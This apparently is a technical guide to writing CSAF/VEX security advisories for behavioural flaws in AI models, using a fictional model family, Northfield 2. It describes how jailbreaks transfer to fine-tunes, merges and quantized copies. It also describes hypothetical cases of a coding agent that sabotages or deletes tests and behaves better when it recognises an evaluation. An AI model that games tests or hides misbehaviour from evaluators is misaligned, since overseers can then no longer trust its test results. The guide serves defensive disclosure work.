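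For a behavioral flaw, the best definition of "affected" is that a model fails the test. OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) Version 2.0* defines a vulnerability as "functional behavior" that violates a security policy, without mentioning where the behavior comes from. But if "affected" means failing the test, most readers have to test a model themselves to find out whether it is affected, and they can't do that if the prompts are restricted.

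The best approach is to define "affected" as failing the test and to use a rule to predict the status of untested models. If a model is later tested, the result replaces the prediction. The author should mark which entries are predictions, so that a maker who disputes one knows the model hasn't been tested.

### Models missing from the list

CISA does not require a VEX author to list every product, and a product's absence does not imply any status. A descendant may be missing because it does not have the flaw, because Northfield hasn't tested it, or because Northfield doesn't know it exists.

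Readers can easily assume that an unlisted descendant is safe. The React team knew every release it had made, so a React user whose version fell outside the published ranges could reasonably conclude that it was unaffected, but Northfield doesn't know every model that other people have made from its weights. A scanner also shows no alert both for a model that passed a test and for one that nobody has checked. A longer list can make the mistake more likely, because a customer who sees 80 descendants on it may assume that any model not listed passed.

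Unsafe model files already raise a similar problem. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, mostly for problems such as code that can run when someone loads the file. They found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, of which 43 were flagged themselves. The other 376 were not necessarily safe. One flagged text classifier had 24 fine-tunes, but most had never been scanned and only four had moved to a safer file format. A behavioral flaw is even harder to rule out, because changing the file format doesn't remove it.

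Northfield can reduce the confusion by using the advisory's summary to state the limits of its search: "On October 5, 2026, we found 100 declared descendants on Hugging Face. We have tested ten of them. A model that is not listed here may still have the flaw."

### Whether a descendant contains its base model

Software teams usually decide whether a product might be affected by checking whether it contains the vulnerable component. CISA also lets an author name a component separately and give it a different status from the product. For example, if an application runs Northfield 2 behind a filter that reliably blocks the jailbreak, the advisory can list Northfield 2 as affected and the application as not affected. This approach also works for an adapter in a separate file.

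The comparison to a copied software library fits a fine-tune less well, because training may have changed every weight. A fine-tune is like a copy that someone has edited throughout, except that nobody can check whether the faulty lines are still there. Its origin is a good reason to suspect that it has the flaw, but doesn't prove that the flaw survived.

A distilled student may contain none of its teacher's weights. Its maker could truthfully declare that the vulnerable component is not present, even if the student learned the flaw from the teacher's answers. Hong and colleagues classify distillation separately from fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and merges.

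Behavior can pass between models unintentionally. Hong and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements that Claude 3 had made up, because developers had accidentally included Claude 3's outputs in the training data. An inventory of components would not have revealed this. For a behavioral flaw, whether a model contains the affected component should therefore help an advisory's author choose which models to test, but it should not determine which ones are listed as affected.

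### Default statuses

A default status applies until someone tests the model. The CSAF field for affected products is called `known_affected`, and OASIS Open says it is for versions "known to be affected", so using it for a prediction stretches its meaning. The main argument for listing an untested model there anyway is that a false alarm leads its maker to run a test, while omitting a flawed model leaves its users exposed. "Affected" also means that the advisory's author recommends some action, which may be as simple as testing the model. But the inheritance experiments should give a good reason to expect the flaw, and the advisory should note that the status is a prediction.

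The defaults below are for a jailbreak of Northfield 2. "Undetermined" means "under investigation" if the publisher plans to test the model. Otherwise it means `unknown`, the new status in the CSAF 2.1 draft. A result is "clear" if its whole confidence interval lies on one side of the 5% threshold.

| Transformation | Default | Reason | Result that should change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy under another name | Affected | It has the same weights | A correction to Northfield 2's own status |
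| Quantized copy | Affected | Jailbreaks mostly survive rounding | A clear pass by that exact file |
| Adapter with the original base | Affected | Jailbreaks worked about as often on adapters as on full fine-tunes | A clear pass by the combination |
| Adapter with a repaired base | Undetermined | The maker trained it for the old weights | Any clear result for the combination |
| Ordinary fine-tune | Affected | Jailbreaks found on the original often worked on fine-tunes | A clear pass |
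| Long further training on general text | Undetermined | It can change the model much more than the fine-tunes in the experiments | Any clear result |
| Merge of affected models only | Affected | Jailbreaks made for a shared base still worked on merges | A clear pass |
| Merge with any other model | Undetermined | The outcome depends on the parents and their shares | Any clear result |
| Distilled student | Undetermined | Transfer is possible but varies, especially between different bases | Any clear result |

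The default for fine-tunes is the most open to dispute. With ordinary jailbreak prompts, the average success rates Tan and colleagues found were all above Northfield's threshold. They assumed the attacker knows which model the fine-tune came from and has that model's weights, which is realistic for a model with published weights and a parent label. But the success rates are averages, so some fine-tunes listed as affected will be false alarms.

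A malicious adapter can change a model's behavior without altering the base weights, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Testing the base model alone therefore can't show that it is unaffected when combined with an adapter. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that models that are each safe alone can become harmful when merged, so a merge should not inherit a "not affected" status from its parents.

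Some models fit more than one row. A student that started from Northfield 2's own weights is also a fine-tune, so it should have the fine-tune's default. For a longer chain, such as a 4-bit copy of a fine-tune, the author should start from the nearest ancestor with a test result. The 4-bit copy is affected if the fine-tune clearly failed, but undetermined if the fine-tune clearly passed, because rounding can make a model more likely to comply. Anything made from an undetermined model is also undetermined.

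Other flaws need different defaults. For a backdoor, an advisory should list every model that started from the affected weights as affected, even if a test without the trigger finds nothing. For flattery or sabotaged tests, there is less evidence about ordinary fine-tunes and merges, so "undetermined" is a fairer default for them, though exact copies would still be affected.

A clear pass is enough to remove a predicted "affected" status. It may also be enough for "not affected", depending on who ran the test and how thorough it was.

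### Writing a model family in CSAF

A list of tested models is easy to write in CSAF. A rule such as "all quantized copies of Northfield 2" takes more work, because a program can't apply it and the author has to expand it into a list of individual models.

Groups help with the action statements for affected models, because the right action depends on the transformation. Someone with a quantized copy can switch to a copy of a repaired release, but someone with a fine-tune has to wait for its maker to rebuild it. If the author makes one group per transformation, a single action statement can cover each group. This extract follows the CSAF 2.1 draft and leaves out the definitions of the individual models:

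```json
"product_tree": {
  "product_groups": [
    {
      "group_id": "GROUP-QUANTIZED",
      "summary": "Quantized copies of Northfield 2",
      "product_ids": ["NF2-MILLBROOK-Q4", "NF2-MILLBROOK-Q8"]
    }
  ],
  "product_paths": [
    {
      "beginning_product_reference": "HARBOR-LEGAL",
      "full_product_name": {
        "name": "Northfield 2 with the Harbor legal adapter",
        "product_id": "NF2-WITH-HARBOR"
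      },
      "subpaths": [
        {
          "category": "installed_with",
          "next_product_reference": "NF2"
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
},
"vulnerabilities": [
  {
    "product_status": {
      "known_affected": ["NF2", "NF2-MILLBROOK-Q4",
                         "NF2-MILLBROOK-Q8", "NF2-WITH-HARBOR"],
      "unknown": ["OAKLEY-STUDENT"]
    },
    "remediations": [
      {
        "category": "mitigation",
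        "details": "Filter requests and run the published test on your copy.",
        "group_ids": ["GROUP-QUANTIZED"],
        "product_ids": ["NF2", "NF2-WITH-HARBOR"]
      }
    ]
  }
]
```

CSAF 2.0 combines the adapter with its base through an entry under `relationships` instead of a product path. The entry lists the adapter as `product_reference` and the base as `relates_to_product_reference`. The hashes should stay with the two separate models. OASIS Open warns that a program can't determine which status applies if two products share an identifier but have different statuses. This could happen if an author gave the hash of Northfield 2 both to the bare model and to a filtered version that isn't affected.

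The student model in the `unknown` list has no remedy attached. The draft discourages workarounds and mitigations for products whose status is unknown or under investigation, so advice to test these products belongs in a note. Version 2.0 has no `unknown` list, so the note should also name the models in that version.

An author could try to cover every descendant by listing one affected product called "Any model made from Northfield 2". This would be valid CSAF, since a product needs only a name and an ID, and CISA allows a VEX statement to cover a set of products. A person would understand the entry, but a program couldn't match it to a model in a company's inventory.

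The entry would also cover models that don't exist yet, including a future fine-tune that removes the flaw. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) cautions that a statement about "all versions" includes future ones. A status that covers a set must also be correct for every model in it. When one fine-tune passes the test and its status changes, the author needs a separate statement for it, which is simpler if the models are already listed individually.

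A registered extension to CSAF 2.1 could store the rule in machine-readable form. Tools that support the extension could then suggest unlisted models to test. Bills of materials can't do this yet, because CycloneDX does not connect vulnerability entries to dependencies between models, as *TAIBOM* (2025) reports.

CSAF has no status for "any model that fails this test", so the definition and the test go in a note on the flaw. The makers who run the test publish their own VEX statements with the same identifier.

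### The same flaw in unrelated models

The fiction jailbreak may also work on models unrelated to Northfield 2. Their status cannot be predicted from ancestry, so they should have no default status and each needs its own test.

Some jailbreaks are more urgent to test than others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that stronger jailbreaks transfer more readily. A jailbreak that works nearly every time on Northfield 2 is therefore a good reason to warn other developers before publication, while one that barely passes the threshold is a weaker reason.

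Another company's model can fail Northfield's test without having the same flaw. Northfield's usage policy partly defines the flaw class, and the other developer may permit some of the answers that Northfield forbids. The author has to check the test against that developer's policy, or against what the model's users can reasonably expect.

If the model does have the flaw, its developer should normally publish a separate advisory, since Northfield's repaired release won't help the model's users. The two advisories can share an identifier and link to each other. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could instead list both models in one notice, each with its own developer and action statement. The second model then has its own family, and the default statuses apply to its descendants in the same way.

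## Who can claim "not affected", and on what evidence

A wrong "not affected" status is worse than no statement, because the model's users stop looking for the flaw. The author's reason for the status is therefore important, whether it is one of VEX's five justifications or an impact statement.

### The five justifications

CISA defined the five justifications in 2022 with examples from ordinary software. The first is `component_not_present`. For instance, a product written in Python and Elixir can't have the Log4j flaw because it contains no Java. An application built on an unrelated model can use this justification for a backdoor that someone planted in Northfield 2's weights. So can an application whose maker has replaced Northfield 2, even if an inventory still lists the old model. The justification is weak evidence that a product is unaffected by a flaw that unrelated models share or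 that a distilled student can learn, because the product may have the flaw without containing Northfield 2.

The justification `vulnerable_code_not_present` is for a product that contains the component but not the faulty part, for example because the compiler removed a function or the product uses a version from before the fault was introduced. The second case has a rough equivalent in AI. If someone poisoned the last month of Northfield 2's training data, a fine-tune made from weights saved before that month was not trained on the poisoned data. Most behavioral flaws have no separate part that a fine-tune could lack, so this justification seldom fits.

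The justification `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` applies when a program contains faulty code but never runs it. It suits an application that keeps an old model on disk as a backup but never loads it. A running model uses the same weights for good and bad answers, so the flaw has no separate path. Some models use only part of their weights for each word, but the input affects which part, and an attacker can choose the input.

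This justification is more plausible for a flaw that requires a tool. CISA accepts it for code that runs only on a hardware module that isn't installed. Similarly, if a model has a habit of deleting failed tests, the claim holds for a chatbot that is built on the model and can't edit files, but not for the model itself.

The justification `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` applies only if an attacker cannot trigger the flaw without first exploiting another one. A factory program might be able to use it for the fiction jailbreak if the program sends Northfield 2 only a fixed prompt and readings from the factory's own sensors. A program that summarizes email could not, because anyone can send it text. The justification is irrelevant to sabotaged tests and flattery, since both can occur without an adversary.

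The maker of a model with a filter in front of it will want to claim `inline_mitigations_already_exist`, which CISA allows only if attackers can't subvert the protection, users can't configure or disable it, and it completely prevents exploitation through "known attack vectors". One example is a device with a built-in firewall whose settings the user can't reach.

An input filter rarely meets these conditions. If the weights are public, anyone can run them without the filter. Users of a hosted service can't switch the filter off, but attackers can reword a request until it gets through. Because the advisory describes a flaw class, a reworded prompt from that class is also a known attack, so a supplier can't claim to stop every known attack just by blocking the published prompts.

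Limits on a model's output can be strong enough to justify a claim of "not affected". Suppose an application uses Northfield 2 to sort customers' messages, accepts only one of five labels from it, such as "billing" or "delivery", and discards everything else. No jailbreak can then get weapon instructions out of the application. An attacker could still cause a wrong label, which is a different flaw.

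Most of these valid claims concern an application and can't be reused for the model. A fine-tune also shouldn't inherit its parent's "not affected" status. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) warns against assuming that a component's status applies to the products that use it. It allows a possible exception when the component or the vulnerable code is absent, as long as nobody reintroduces the code downstream. That exception is unsafe for models, because fine-tuning can create a flaw without anyone adding a component.

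### When to use an impact statement

If a model passes its tests but nothing in its construction explains why, none of the five justifications fits, and the author should write an impact statement. In CSAF, it goes in the `threats` field under the category `impact`. Here is one for an invented hospital's fine-tune of Northfield 2:

```json
"product_status": {
  "known_not_affected": ["HOSPITAL-TRIAGE-3"]
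},
"threats": [
  {
    "category": "impact",
    "date": "2026-11-12T00:00:00Z",
    "details": "0 of 300 attempts succeeded, against 69 of 300 on Northfield 2. Each attempt used a different prompt, with no filter or system prompt. The upper 95% limit is about 1% for prompts of this kind. Two testers with access to the weights then spent 40 hours writing new prompts, without success. We will repeat the tests by May 12, 2027.",
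    "product_ids": ["HOSPITAL-TRIAGE-3"]
  }
]
```

OASIS Open wants the text supporting a "not affected" claim to describe why the vulnerability cannot be exploited, which no behavioral test can show. CISA asks for an explanation of "how or why" the product is not affected, and a test result reported with its limits is a reasonable answer.

Programs can't act on free text, but it would be a mistake to add the nearest justification just so that customers' tools will accept the statement. CISA intends the justifications to support automated decisions, so a false one could make a tool dismiss the flaw before anyone reads the explanation.

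### What a clean test can support

If a model's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For 300 clean attempts, the upper limit p is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The two-sided Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of about 1.3%. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 clean attempts.

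Fifty-nine attempts without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate below Northfield's 5% threshold. That is enough to remove a predicted "affected" status, but "not affected" should require more evidence, because readers who see it will take no precautions. For weapon instructions, even 1% may be too high, since attackers can try repeatedly. A sensible minimum would be 300 different prompts, followed by a serious attempt to break the model. A model that passes only the smaller test can stay "under investigation" while testing continues.

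The judge's errors can distort the calculation. Northfield's judge counts 5% of failed attempts as successes, so even a model without the flaw would appear to show it in about 15 of 300 attempts. People should therefore check every answer the judge flags. The judge also misses 10% of successes, which raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.1%.

A clean result also needs a comparison, because a broken test would give the same result as a safe model. The hospital ran the same 300 prompts on Northfield 2 and got 69 successes, so the prompts and the judge were working.

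Above all, the 1% limit applies only to prompts like the ones the hospital tried. Those prompts came from people who had been attacking Northfield 2, and fine-tuning may have changed which wordings work. A fixed list of prompts can therefore make a fine-tune look safer than it is, as Tan and colleagues' results with transferred prompts suggest.

Adaptive testing addresses this problem. Testers look at how the model responds, change their approach and try again, as an attacker would. If they have the weights, they can also run an automated search against that exact model. When they find a prompt that works, they should write variations on it and measure how often those succeed.

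When adaptive testers find nothing, the formula doesn't apply, because each attempt depends on the ones before. The author should instead report how many people tested the model, how many hours they spent, what access they had and which methods they used. Giving the same testers the parent model also helps. If they break Northfield 2 in an hour and fail to break the fine-tune in forty, that is much better evidence than the forty hours alone.

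### When a claim should expire

A "not affected" claim about published weights can become false even though the weights don't change, because attacks improve. VEX doesn't require an expiry date, but CISA's guidance lets an author reaffirm a status by updating only its timestamp. Someone who claims "not affected" for a jailbreak could promise to reaffirm it every six months, after repeating the tests with recent attacks.

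Some events should end the claim sooner:

- Someone publishes a new attack in the same flaw class.
- The maker changes the weights, or the filter or system prompt on which the claim depends.
- The operator of a hosted model changes the model behind an alias.
- Someone finds an error in the judge or the prompts.

The status should then return to "under investigation" if the author plans to test again. If not, `unknown` is more accurate where the format allows it.

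Most programs will keep accepting a claim after the expiry date in its impact statement, because the date is only text. Companies that rely on such claims can set their own limit by having their tools flag any "not affected" status for a behavioral flaw if nobody has updated that status for six months.

### Models that recognize a test

Tests of misaligned behavior have a further weakness called evaluation awareness. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary work. The clues could include an artificial task, an empty file system or an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat.

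Suppose Northfield's coding agent sabotages 4% of the tasks where it gets stuck, but never does so when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of the test tasks, the measured rate will be about 0.4%. The chance of seeing no sabotage in 300 tasks is then 0.996³⁰⁰, or 30%. With that result, the tester would report an upper limit of 1%, a quarter of the rate that users experience. Adding more tasks of the same kind would bring the estimate closer to 0.4%, not to 4%.

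This is less of a problem for jailbreak tests, because a real attack looks much like a test. If a model refuses a tester because the prompt looks suspicious, it will probably refuse an attacker too.

Testers can make an agent less likely to recognize an evaluation by using tasks from real work, with the original files and the usual clutter. If the agent writes out its reasoning, they can compare the tasks where it mentions being evaluated with the tasks where it doesn't, though it may recognize an evaluation without mentioning it. Records from ordinary use are better evidence. For example, a company with permission to examine the work can check whether its agent's changes deleted any software tests.

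A clean laboratory test should not be enough to claim "not affected" for a misaligned tendency. The advisory's author also needs records from ordinary use, or a reason that doesn't depend on the model behaving well, such as the agent having no permission to edit the tests.

### Who should make the claim

Anyone can make a VEX statement about any product. CISA lists suppliers, researchers, coordinators, auditors and regulators among the possible authors. If an open-source project has no active maintainers, its users can write the statement, which is useful when the uploader of a popular quantized copy has stopped answering messages.

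| Author | Access | Knowledge | Incentive | What it can credibly call "not affected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Its own models, all the test prompts and any published descendants | How the flaw works, but little about other makers' training | May play down the flaw or blame the makers of descendants | Its other releases and the descendants it has tested |
| Maker of a fine-tune | Its own weights and training data | What has changed since the base model | Wants customers to keep using the model | Its own model |
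| Model hub | The files that people upload | Hashes and declared parents, but seldom behavior | May prefer cheap automatic checks and few disputes | Little, unless it runs the behavioral test |
| Deployer | The whole application, though perhaps not the weights | Its filters, tools and system prompts | Wants to avoid interrupting a service | Its own application |
| Outside evaluator | Published weights or a hosted service | Attacks that have worked on other models | Gains attention by finding flaws, but may depend on the developer for access or money | The exact versions it has tested |
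| Coordinator | Reports and vendors' replies | Who has said what, and when | Wants the parties to cooperate | Products for which it has checked someone's evidence |

The maker of a model is usually the right party to claim "not affected", because it can test the weights and describe the training. But the maker also has the most to gain from a favorable result, so for a serious flaw it should have an outside evaluator repeat the test and link to the result.

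CSAF's publisher categories don't reliably indicate what an advisory's author knows. OASIS Open defines "vendor" to include resellers and distributors as well as developers and maintainers, so a model hub could call itself a vendor of a fine-tune it has never run. The hub should use the `issuing_authority` field, which describes the publisher's responsibilities, to state that it only distributes the model.

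### Resolving conflicting statements

Suppose the hospital lists its fine-tune as "not affected", and a month later an outside evaluator lists it as "affected" after 31 of 200 attempts succeeded. A customer's software may show whichever statement it loaded last. The customer can work through these steps instead:

1. **Check that the statements concern the same thing.** Compare the flaw identifiers, the hashes of the weights, and any filter or system prompt. If the evaluator tested a 4-bit copy, both statements may be right.
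2. **Verify the signatures.** CISA recommends that authors sign VEX documents. A valid signature is good evidence of who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the test was sound. Give no weight to an unsigned statement from an unknown author unless someone can repeat the test.
3. **Consider the author's role.** The role field is optional, and authors fill it in themselves. CISA considers it reasonable to treat suppliers as authoritative about their own products but leaves the choice to the reader. The hospital deserves that trust about its training data, which only it has seen, but not about a success rate that others can measure.
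4. **Compare the dates of the tests.** A newer statement from the same author replaces the older one. Between different authors, a newer test deserves more weight only if it covers newer attacks or a newer version.
5. **Compare the evidence.** A success that others can reproduce outweighs a clean test, which may simply have missed it.
6. **Repeat the disputed attempts if the conflict remains.** Someone independent of both sides should run them on the same version. Until then, treat the model as affected.

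In the fourth step, the date of a CSAF file can be misleading. Under the 2.1 draft, anyone who modifies and republishes another party's file must start a new revision history, so a test from March can appear in a file dated November. The dates in the `flags` and `threats` fields are more useful because they record when someone made the assessment.

A coordinator that publishes its own file can't list the fine-tune as both affected and not affected for the same flaw. If the evaluator's result is reproducible, the coordinator should choose "affected". It can record the hospital's objection under `involvements` as `disputed`, limited to the hospital's model. Readers will see that the hospital denies its model has the flaw, while Northfield may well have accepted it.

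### Legal duties in the EU

Being able to publish a claim doesn't create a legal duty to publish it. In the EU, the AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and offers it under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider.

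According to the European Commission (2025), anyone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose that Northfield 2 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens. At the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or about 2 × 10²⁴. To reach it, the hospital would have to train the whole model on nearly 5 trillion tokens. Training on 100 million tokens would take about 1/47,000 as many operations as the threshold.

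If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model is classed as having systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present. The criterion is poorly suited to behavioral flaws, because a small amount of harmless training can sharply weaken a model's refusals. Someone who fine-tunes a model this way may create the flaw and still not count as a provider. The guidelines call the criterion indicative, which leaves some room for exceptions, but the Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the deciding test.

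A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary for that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Incident reports cover harm that has occurred, so a flaw found in a laboratory wouldn't normally require one.

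The AI Act's closest equivalent to an advisory requirement is the duty of model providers to keep documentation up to date for companies that build the model into their systems. The documentation must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, so the duty doesn't cover many of the models that other people are most likely to modify. Uploading a model to a hub doesn't transfer the duties, because the developer remains the provider.

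The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since August 2, 2026, although models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which supervises the rules, has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected them to intensify after August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

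The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. It does not use the AI Act's one-third criterion. An application that contains a model is clearly such a product, but it is less certain whether a file of weights is one by itself. The Act generally excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially and services that run only in the cloud, unless the service supports a product the manufacturer sells.

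Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 of that Act has required manufacturers to report two kinds of event to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

| Event | Early warning | Fuller notification | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actively exploited vulnerability in the product | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |
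| A severe incident affecting the product's security | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within a month after the fuller notification |

Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements start on December 11, 2027, including the duty to publish information about vulnerabilities that manufacturers have fixed.

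Under this Act, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A prompt injection that steals files from a company's office assistant would qualify. Jailbreaking a model on your own computer would not, because you have the owner's permission, and neither would a coding agent sabotaging tests, because no malicious actor is involved. The Act therefore does not require the makers of most models with behavioral flaws to disclose anything.

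Customers can ask for more in a contract. CISA mentions contract terms as one possible reason a party may have to issue VEX information. A clinic that buys the hospital's fine-tune could require the hospital to provide a status, with the test results attached, within a set number of days of any Northfield advisory.

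## Fixes, revisions and publication

An advisory's recommended actions go in CSAF's `remediations` field. The right category for each action depends on whether it removes the flaw or only makes it harder to trigger.

### What can go in the remedy field

The 2.1 draft from OASIS Open has seven categories of remedy. A `vendor_fix` is an official fix from the product's original author, and readers may assume it fully resolves the flaw unless otherwise noted. A `mitigation` reduces the risk without resolving the flaw, and a `workaround` is a configuration that avoids exposure to the flaw. Three categories are for flaws without a fix: `fix_planned`, which should include a date, `no_fix_planned` and `none_available`. An `optional_patch` is an update that nobody needs but some users may want, for instance to stop a security scanner from flagging the product.

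| Remedy | Status | Category |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, trained without the cause of the flaw | New release "fixed" if it passes its tests, old release "affected" | `vendor_fix` for the old release |
| Further safety training | Usually both releases "affected", with the new one also recommended | `mitigation`, or `vendor_fix` if the new release earns "fixed" |
| Input or output filter | Model "affected"; an application is "fixed" only if the filter makes the forbidden result impossible | `mitigation` for the model |
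| Changed system prompt | "Affected" | `mitigation` |
| Restricted access | "Affected" | `workaround` if it removes something the flaw needs, such as permission to edit tests; otherwise `mitigation` |
| Withdrawal of the model | "Affected" | `no_fix_planned`, plus a `workaround` that names a replacement |

Most repairs to a model's behavior are mitigations rather than fixes. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies) reports that a team that tests models with most of the leading developers broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tried, including GPT-5. The safeguards had still made the attacks much harder, which is worth telling users.

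A developer should therefore call a release "fixed" only on evidence that would also support "not affected", because users drop their precautions in both cases. CSAF does not let an author attach a mitigation to a product listed as "fixed". If Northfield still wants people to run a filter in front of its new release, it should list the release as "affected".

Suppose Northfield gives its model more safety training and releases the result as Northfield 2.1. The fiction jailbreak now succeeds in 24 of 300 attempts, or 8%, down from 23%. The 95% interval runs from about 5.4% to 11.6%, which is still above the 5% threshold:

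```json
"product_status": {
  "known_affected": ["NF2", "NF2-1"],
  "recommended": ["NF2-1"]
},
"remediations": [
  {
    "category": "mitigation",
    "details": "Switch to Northfield 2.1, which reduces the success rate from 23% to 8%.",
    "product_ids": ["NF2"]
  },
  {
    "category": "fix_planned",
    "details": "We expect to release a further repair by March 1, 2027.",
    "product_ids": ["NF2", "NF2-1"]
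  }
]
```

Even a release at 2%, which would pass Northfield's test, should stay "affected" for a flaw as serious as giving weapon instructions, because people would know of prompts that still work on it.

### Hosted models and published weights

The developer of a hosted model can replace it at any time without telling anyone. In its note on the two jailbreaks, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak", but the solution section doesn't identify the vendors, the changes or the dates. A customer who had tested one of these services in March 2025 couldn't tell whether the result still applied.

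Northfield should list its service before and after such an update as two products, each with a dated URI. The earlier product stays "affected", with a `vendor_fix` containing the date of the update and a note that users don't have to install anything. Users may still have to check work the model did before that date. Any older snapshot that customers can still select also stays "affected".

A later update can bring the flaw back. Northfield can watch for this by running 20 different prompts a day. If the success rate returned to 23%, the chance of at least one success on the first day would be 1 − 0.77²⁰, or 99.5%. At a success rate of 5%, that chance would be only 64%, so Northfield should also repeat the full test after every major update.

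Nobody can recall published weights. If Northfield deletes its repository, the copies on other people's computers keep working, and so do the models made from them. Northfield 2 therefore stays "affected" permanently, and the advisory should keep the model's hashes so that programs can still recognize old copies. Deleting the weights also makes it harder for developers of derived models to run the old model for comparison. Northfield could instead keep the weights available on request, with a warning.

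Northfield's new weights are a `vendor_fix` for Northfield 2. They are not a `vendor_fix` for a bank's fine-tune of Northfield 2, because the bank is the author of the fine-tune. Until the bank rebuilds its model, Northfield can recommend only a mitigation or workaround for the fine-tune. If the bank has abandoned the model, the advisory can list `no_fix_planned` alongside the mitigation or workaround.

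### Verifying a fix

To verify a fix, testers should run the old and new releases under the same conditions, with the same judge, and check that the old release still fails. They also need prompts that the people who trained the new release have never seen, in case that release has only learned to refuse the familiar ones. Testers should then try to break the fix, adapting their attacks as they go.

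The test should also include harmless requests. A model that refuses to write any fiction would pass a test for the fiction jailbreak, but users would have a good reason to go back to the old release. Northfield should also test each quantized copy it distributes, since rounding can change how often a model complies.

Later fine-tuning can undo a repair because it can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. A "fixed" status therefore applies to one snapshot rather than to the whole model family, which may later include new fine-tunes.

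If the bank rebuilds its fine-tune from a fixed release, the new version should start as "under investigation". After it passes, the bank can list it as "fixed" and the previous version as "affected". A company that makes its first fine-tune from the same release has no flawed version to replace, so if its model passes, "not affected" is the better status.

### From private notice to public feed

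Northfield should first write privately to the makers of affected descendants. CISA notes that one supplier can use VEX to inform others in private, so the notice can be a machine-readable file from the start. The file should contain the test, the prompts, the known statuses and the planned publication date. A sharing group ID in the file identifies the recipients. OASIS Open advises using a new group ID for each case, because the participants usually differ.

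Northfield can't notify 100 makers without a serious risk of a leak. It could begin with the makers of the most widely used descendants and of those with access to sensitive tools, and add others shortly before publication. Recipients should run the prompts only on systems they control. Dahlman (2026) warns in *Re*, a reply in a mailing-list discussion of disclosure and language models, that most model providers collect non-enterprise users' data for training by default. A recipient who pastes an embargoed prompt into a consumer chatbot may therefore be giving it to the provider as training data.

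The period of secrecy before publication is called an embargo. CSAF records its planned end as a future `disclosure_date`, which the author should update if the plan changes. Existing practice varies widely:

- Dahlman gives the maximum embargo on the open-source security lists as 14 days.
- OpenAI asks people who report software vulnerabilities to stay silent until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", with no fixed limit.
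- 0DIN (2026), a bug bounty program that Mozilla founded in 2024, published a jailbreak on July 27, 2026 and gives July 15, 2025 as the disclosure date, 377 days earlier.

The 0DIN notice lists eight models, including DeepSeek R1, whose weights are public. People who fine-tuned R1 during those 377 days could not have learned about the jailbreak from the public notice. But 14 days may be too short for a small team to test a fine-tune and put a filter in front of it. About 30 days seems a reasonable compromise for models with published weights. The embargo should not last until there is a complete fix, because there may never be one.

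An embargo does not protect against attackers who already know the jailbreak. Gleave cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. If the prompts leak or someone starts using them, Northfield should publish early, even if many products are still "under investigation".

On the day of release, Northfield publishes the web page and the CSAF file together. The file's status should be `interim` while Northfield expects frequent changes, then `final`. OASIS Open requires authors to put example attacks in marked code blocks, so that software displays them without running them. Code blocks don't protect a company that uses a language model to read advisories, because the model may follow a prompt inside one. Working prompts should therefore go in a separate file, even when they are public.

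The draft's highest level for publishers, "trusted provider", requires each file to have a hash, made with a secure algorithm such as SHA-512, and an OpenPGP signature. A signature must always have at least 30 days of validity left, and ideally 90. An advisory about published weights may stay relevant for years, so Northfield should automate signature renewal.

The feed lists each advisory with links to its hash and signature. Customers' programs find the feed through `provider-metadata.json`, which Northfield can place at a standard address on its website. They can then download only what has changed since they last checked. The maker of a small fine-tune may not want to maintain this setup, but an aggregator can mirror the maker's files and sign them. The aggregator's signature confirms only that nobody has altered the files since the aggregator downloaded them.

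### Revisions and withdrawal

Northfield may not edit a version of the advisory after releasing it. Every change needs a new version number and an entry in the revision history. Under CSAF's preferred numbering, the first release is 1.0.0. The first number goes up when customers have to compare the advisory with their inventories again, the second for other substantial changes, and the third for small corrections.

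| Event | Change to the file | Next version after 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
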